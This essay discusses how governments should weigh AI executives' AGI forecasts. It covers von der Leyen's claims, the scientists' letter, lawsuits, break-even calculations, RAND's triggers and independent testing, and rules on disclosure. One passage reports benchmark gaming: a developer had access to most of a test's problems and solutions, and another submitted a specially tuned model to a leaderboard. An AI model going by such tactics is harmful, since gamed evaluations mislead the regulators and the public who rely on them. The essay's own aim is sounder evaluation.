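On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU's next long-term budget that during talks on the current one "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

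Von der Leyen used the date as one example in an argument for a more flexible EU budget. The EU commits 90% of its current budget at the start, and she wanted more freedom to respond to surprises such as floods, storms and new technology. That argument does not depend on AI approaching human reasoning in 2026, because flexible spending is at least as useful if nobody can tell when that will happen.

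The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The Commission replied about three months later that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission also named four people: Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a prize-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

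On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, as MLex reported in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). More than 200 had signed their letter within a week. In its opening, reproduced in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the scientists called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also asked the Commission to examine such claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

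In that opening, the scientists named the three executives but left out Bengio, who does not run an AI company, so the Commission's sources were somewhat better than the letter implied. But Bengio has campaigned about the dangers of AI, so he was not a neutral source either. The literature also gave little support for 2026. The largest survey of AI researchers, from late 2023, gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047. Outdoing people at every task is a higher standard than "approach human reasoning", but 2047 is very close to the date that von der Leyen presented as outdated.

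A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios," the spokesperson said, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This is a good argument for flexible budgets, but it does not justify giving that date.

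The ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's reply to its request contained at least one link generated with ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link suggests but does not prove that staff looked for some of the sources only after the ICCL asked for them.

Von der Leyen's forecast has turned out better than the scientists expected. They had argued that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Within a year AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which went far beyond approaching human reasoning in mathematics, although its judgement about which goals to pursue was still weak. The scientists had good reason to criticise how the Commission reached its claim but were too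 confident that the claim was wrong.

Von der Leyen relied on company leaders again in her September 2026 State of the Union address. She told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies had said it was "time to slow down with regard to self-recursive models", meaning AI that improves itself. She argued that if the people developing the technology thought so, the EU should too. She promised to bring the companies together to discuss how governments could help, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) adds that she pledged closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other countries.

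This time the leaders' statements were somewhat better evidence, because slowing down could reduce their companies' sales. But it could also protect the companies already in the lead. Four days earlier Amodei had urged rivals to slow down, let outside evaluators work inside their companies and seek an exemption from American antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, while Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. Because the CEOs were divided, an official who follows their opinion has to choose which ones to follow.

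### Leaders' words in plans and lawsuits

The Commission has also included AGI in its written policy, expecting in its AI Continent plan that the next generation of models would bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane (2025) criticise that wording in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. They also criticise Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who claimed that machines now surpass human intelligence and endorsed Huang in the same speech. Their examples show that officials use the industry's language, but not how much that language has affected policy.

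Public Citizen and other nonprofits cited AI company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Their claims are based on California's laws against unfair business practices, and they want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

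Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, so a judge may well consider its leaders' warnings about AI. But to decide how dangerous the models are, the judge would still need evidence of what the models can do. Warnings that AI might threaten humanity usually include no date, and often no probability.

Two months earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued several of the same companies for almost the opposite reason. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). If such lawsuits succeed, issuing warnings will become riskier for leaders, which would make their warnings more credible but probably rarer.

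### When a modest probability is enough

A government needs to know whether the chance of AGI is high enough to justify a particular step, and rarely needs to know exactly when AGI will arrive. How high the chance must be depends on what the step costs and how much harm it would prevent. Two people can therefore accept the same forecast and reasonably make different choices, as RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, points out.

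Suppose a step costs *C* and is useful only if AGI arrives within three years, in which case it avoids a loss of *L*. If *p* is the probability of AGI in that time, the step is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

For example, a government might spend €200 million on a team that tests AI models and plans for emergencies. If the team would prevent €10 billion of damage, the break-even probability is €200 million divided by €10 billion, or 2%. The table compares this with two more expensive steps.

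| Step (invented figures) | Cost | Loss avoided if AGI arrives within three years | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team and emergency plans | €0.2 billion | €10 billion | 2% |
| Large retraining programme | €2.5 billion | €10 billion | 25% |
| Three-year halt to training larger models | €60 billion | €100 billion | 60% |

Suppose officials start with a probability of 20%, and an eager leader's prediction raises it to 27%, as in the earlier example of updating. This changes only the decision about retraining, because the testing team was already justified at 20% and the halt is still not justified at 27%. Officials who first work out the break-even probability for each decision may find that they don't need to settle how credible the leader is.

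Expensive steps need stronger evidence when a government can wait and learn more. At a probability of 27%, starting the retraining programme now has an expected benefit of 0.27 × 10 − 2.5, or €0.2 billion. Suppose the government will know in a year whether AGI is coming, but a programme started then would avoid only half the loss. If it waits, it will spend the money only if AGI is coming, so the expected benefit is 0.27 × (5 − 2.5), or about €0.7 billion. Starting now is better only if the probability is above 33%.

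The option to wait raises the threshold for the testing team only from 2% to about 4%. The example exaggerates the value of waiting, because a year would not bring certainty. But it shows why a government might hire evaluators based on a weak forecast and still want much better evidence before paying for a huge programme or taking an irreversible step.

### What acting on early dates can cost

A 2% threshold is so low that it can justify almost any precaution. RAND warns that people can defend any extra safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Governments should therefore scrutinize the estimated loss as closely as the predicted AGI date, especially since the same leaders often supply both.

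Money spent on AGI also can't be spent on other things. Shrishak and Birhane object on environmental grounds to the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres already used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. But Europe might want more data centres even if AGI were decades away, so only part of the environmental harm, if any, results from believing the leaders.

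Rules written in a hurry could also favour the companies whose leaders named the early dates. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than start-ups can, and restrictions on open models could leave a few companies with most of the power. Nobody can count the research projects that such rules prevent, and RAND thinks governments tend to underestimate the rules' harms because they are spread out and slow to appear.

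A government might also bring AGI closer by preparing for it. Suppose AGI within three years would do €100 billion of damage, and a government starts a crash programme to build it first, which would cut the damage to €80 billion. If the programme also raises the chance of AGI in that time from 20% to 30%, the expected damage rises from €20 billion to €24 billion, not counting the programme's cost.

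The break-even formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the government's choice does not change the probability. RAND therefore recommends asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how their dates would change if a government invested more or reached an agreement with other countries.

### Scenarios, triggers and independent tests

In early 2026, RAND advised preparing for a range of futures without waiting for experts to agree on a date for AGI. RAND used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft, although its researchers directed, checked and revised the work.

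Under this approach, officials would plan for several scenarios instead of a single expected date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and RAND wants governments to prepare for early AGI in the same way. Von der Leyen could have asked which parts of the budget would still make sense if AI approached human reasoning in 2026, in 2035 or after 2050. She could then have argued for flexible spending without relying on anyone's predicted date.

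RAND also wants governments to reassess their plans when observable triggers occur, instead of reacting to interviews and product launches. Its two examples are AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away.

AI has arguably met the first trigger already, at least for software that is easy to test. The second is harder to judge, because the share of a company's code that AI writes does not show how much of its research is automated. A useful trigger needs a written definition and someone outside the companies to decide whether AI has met it.

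RAND does not want triggers to set off automatic responses, because the right response is hard to specify in advance. It notes that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. That history also shows how easily governments could ignore a trigger that only calls for a review. They could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the review and publishing its result.

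The right trigger for government action depends on the policy. RAND thinks security measures should take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if the company has not released the model. Governments can base help for workers on actual changes in jobs and wages, but they need years to build the systems that deliver it, so they should start before the changes appear. They should continue to support research regardless of the latest timeline.

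RAND's third proposal is public funding for tests run outside the companies, which would reduce governments' reliance on the companies' own results. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced how well its o3 model had done on the test. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard. RAND wants independent evaluators to keep some tests secret and renew them often, so that companies cannot train their models for the tests.

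The Commission has more in-house experts than it used to. Its AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, with over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. McNeil's (2026) *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* reported that a team of 38 was added in July. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* describes an expert forum that also advises the office on where the most advanced AI is heading. The forum's membership list is public, so outsiders can check how many members have a financial interest in AI.

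These experts need access to the models. In May 2026 Anthropic briefed the Commission on the hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. A week later OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to give it access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Since 2 August the Commission has had legal powers to evaluate such models itself, so it depends less on the companies' goodwill.

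RAND acknowledges that many of these preparations will not be ready if AGI arrives within the one to four years that some leaders expect. Governments could begin with the quickest ones, such as hiring evaluators and agreeing on access to models.

### Making the statements more informative

Governments can also ask leaders for better statements. The table compares four ways of doing so with the main rules in the EU, California and New York. None of these rules requires a company to forecast when AGI will arrive.

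| Proposal | What officials would gain | Already required? |
|---|---|---|
| A written definition and probability with each AGI forecast | A forecast that they can score | No, but an EU code asks for estimated dates for a company's next risk level |
| Forecasts for the next 3 to 12 months | A track record before AGI arrives | No |
| Confidential briefings | Details that companies would not show to rivals | Partly, through reports to regulators |
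| Standard figures on AI R&D automation | Early warning that progress is speeding up | No, though safety reports may include some |

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring a useful forecast. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code defines levels of risk for its models and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta has refused.

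The AI Office could use these estimates to learn how well each company predicts its own models. But each company defines its own risk levels, which makes the estimates hard to compare. Companies also do not have to publish their safety frameworks in full, so outside forecasters may never see the estimated dates.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal something about automated research, but the law does not require a standard measure of it. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, focuses on safety plans and prompt reports of serious incidents.

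Short-term forecasts would probably help governments the most. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has asked Anthropic to predict, for the next 3 to 12 months, which engineering tasks AI will be able to do by itself and how much it will speed up the company's engineers. Officials would learn within a year whether the predictions were right, although accurate predictions would not prove that a company's AGI date was also right.

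Confidential briefings are useful mainly for details that a company has good reason to hide from rivals or hackers, and less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive. A leader who wants help from officials has the same reason to exaggerate in private as in public, but in private no outsider can challenge the claim. If an official then repeats it in a speech, the public may have to request government documents to find out where it came from. Governments could limit this problem by keeping a written record of each forecast and checking it later.

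Companies are reluctant to be the first to publish figures on AI R&D automation. RAND suggests they could agree on a standard set of measurements, perhaps with a government's help, and share the data with regulators or a trusted group of evaluators. If every company had to report the same measurements on the same day, none would lose much by being open, but outsiders would still need to check the figures.

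All these proposals could backfire if leaders respond by saying less. When Greenblatt criticised Amodei's claim about code, he worried that the criticism would discourage leaders from making any specific predictions, so he promised to make a special effort to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions. His worry is reasonable, because vague statements are already safer for leaders than precise ones.

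Scoring probabilities, instead of marking each forecast right or wrong, would make an honest miss less embarrassing. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event does not happen, a leader who gave it a 30% chance gets a penalty of 0.09, while one who gave it 90% gets 0.81. A leader who believes the chance is 30% would get an average penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.57 for saying 90%.

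A leader raising billions may care more about investors than about a score for accuracy. But if every large company had to file such forecasts, leaders could no longer stay vague to avoid being proved wrong.
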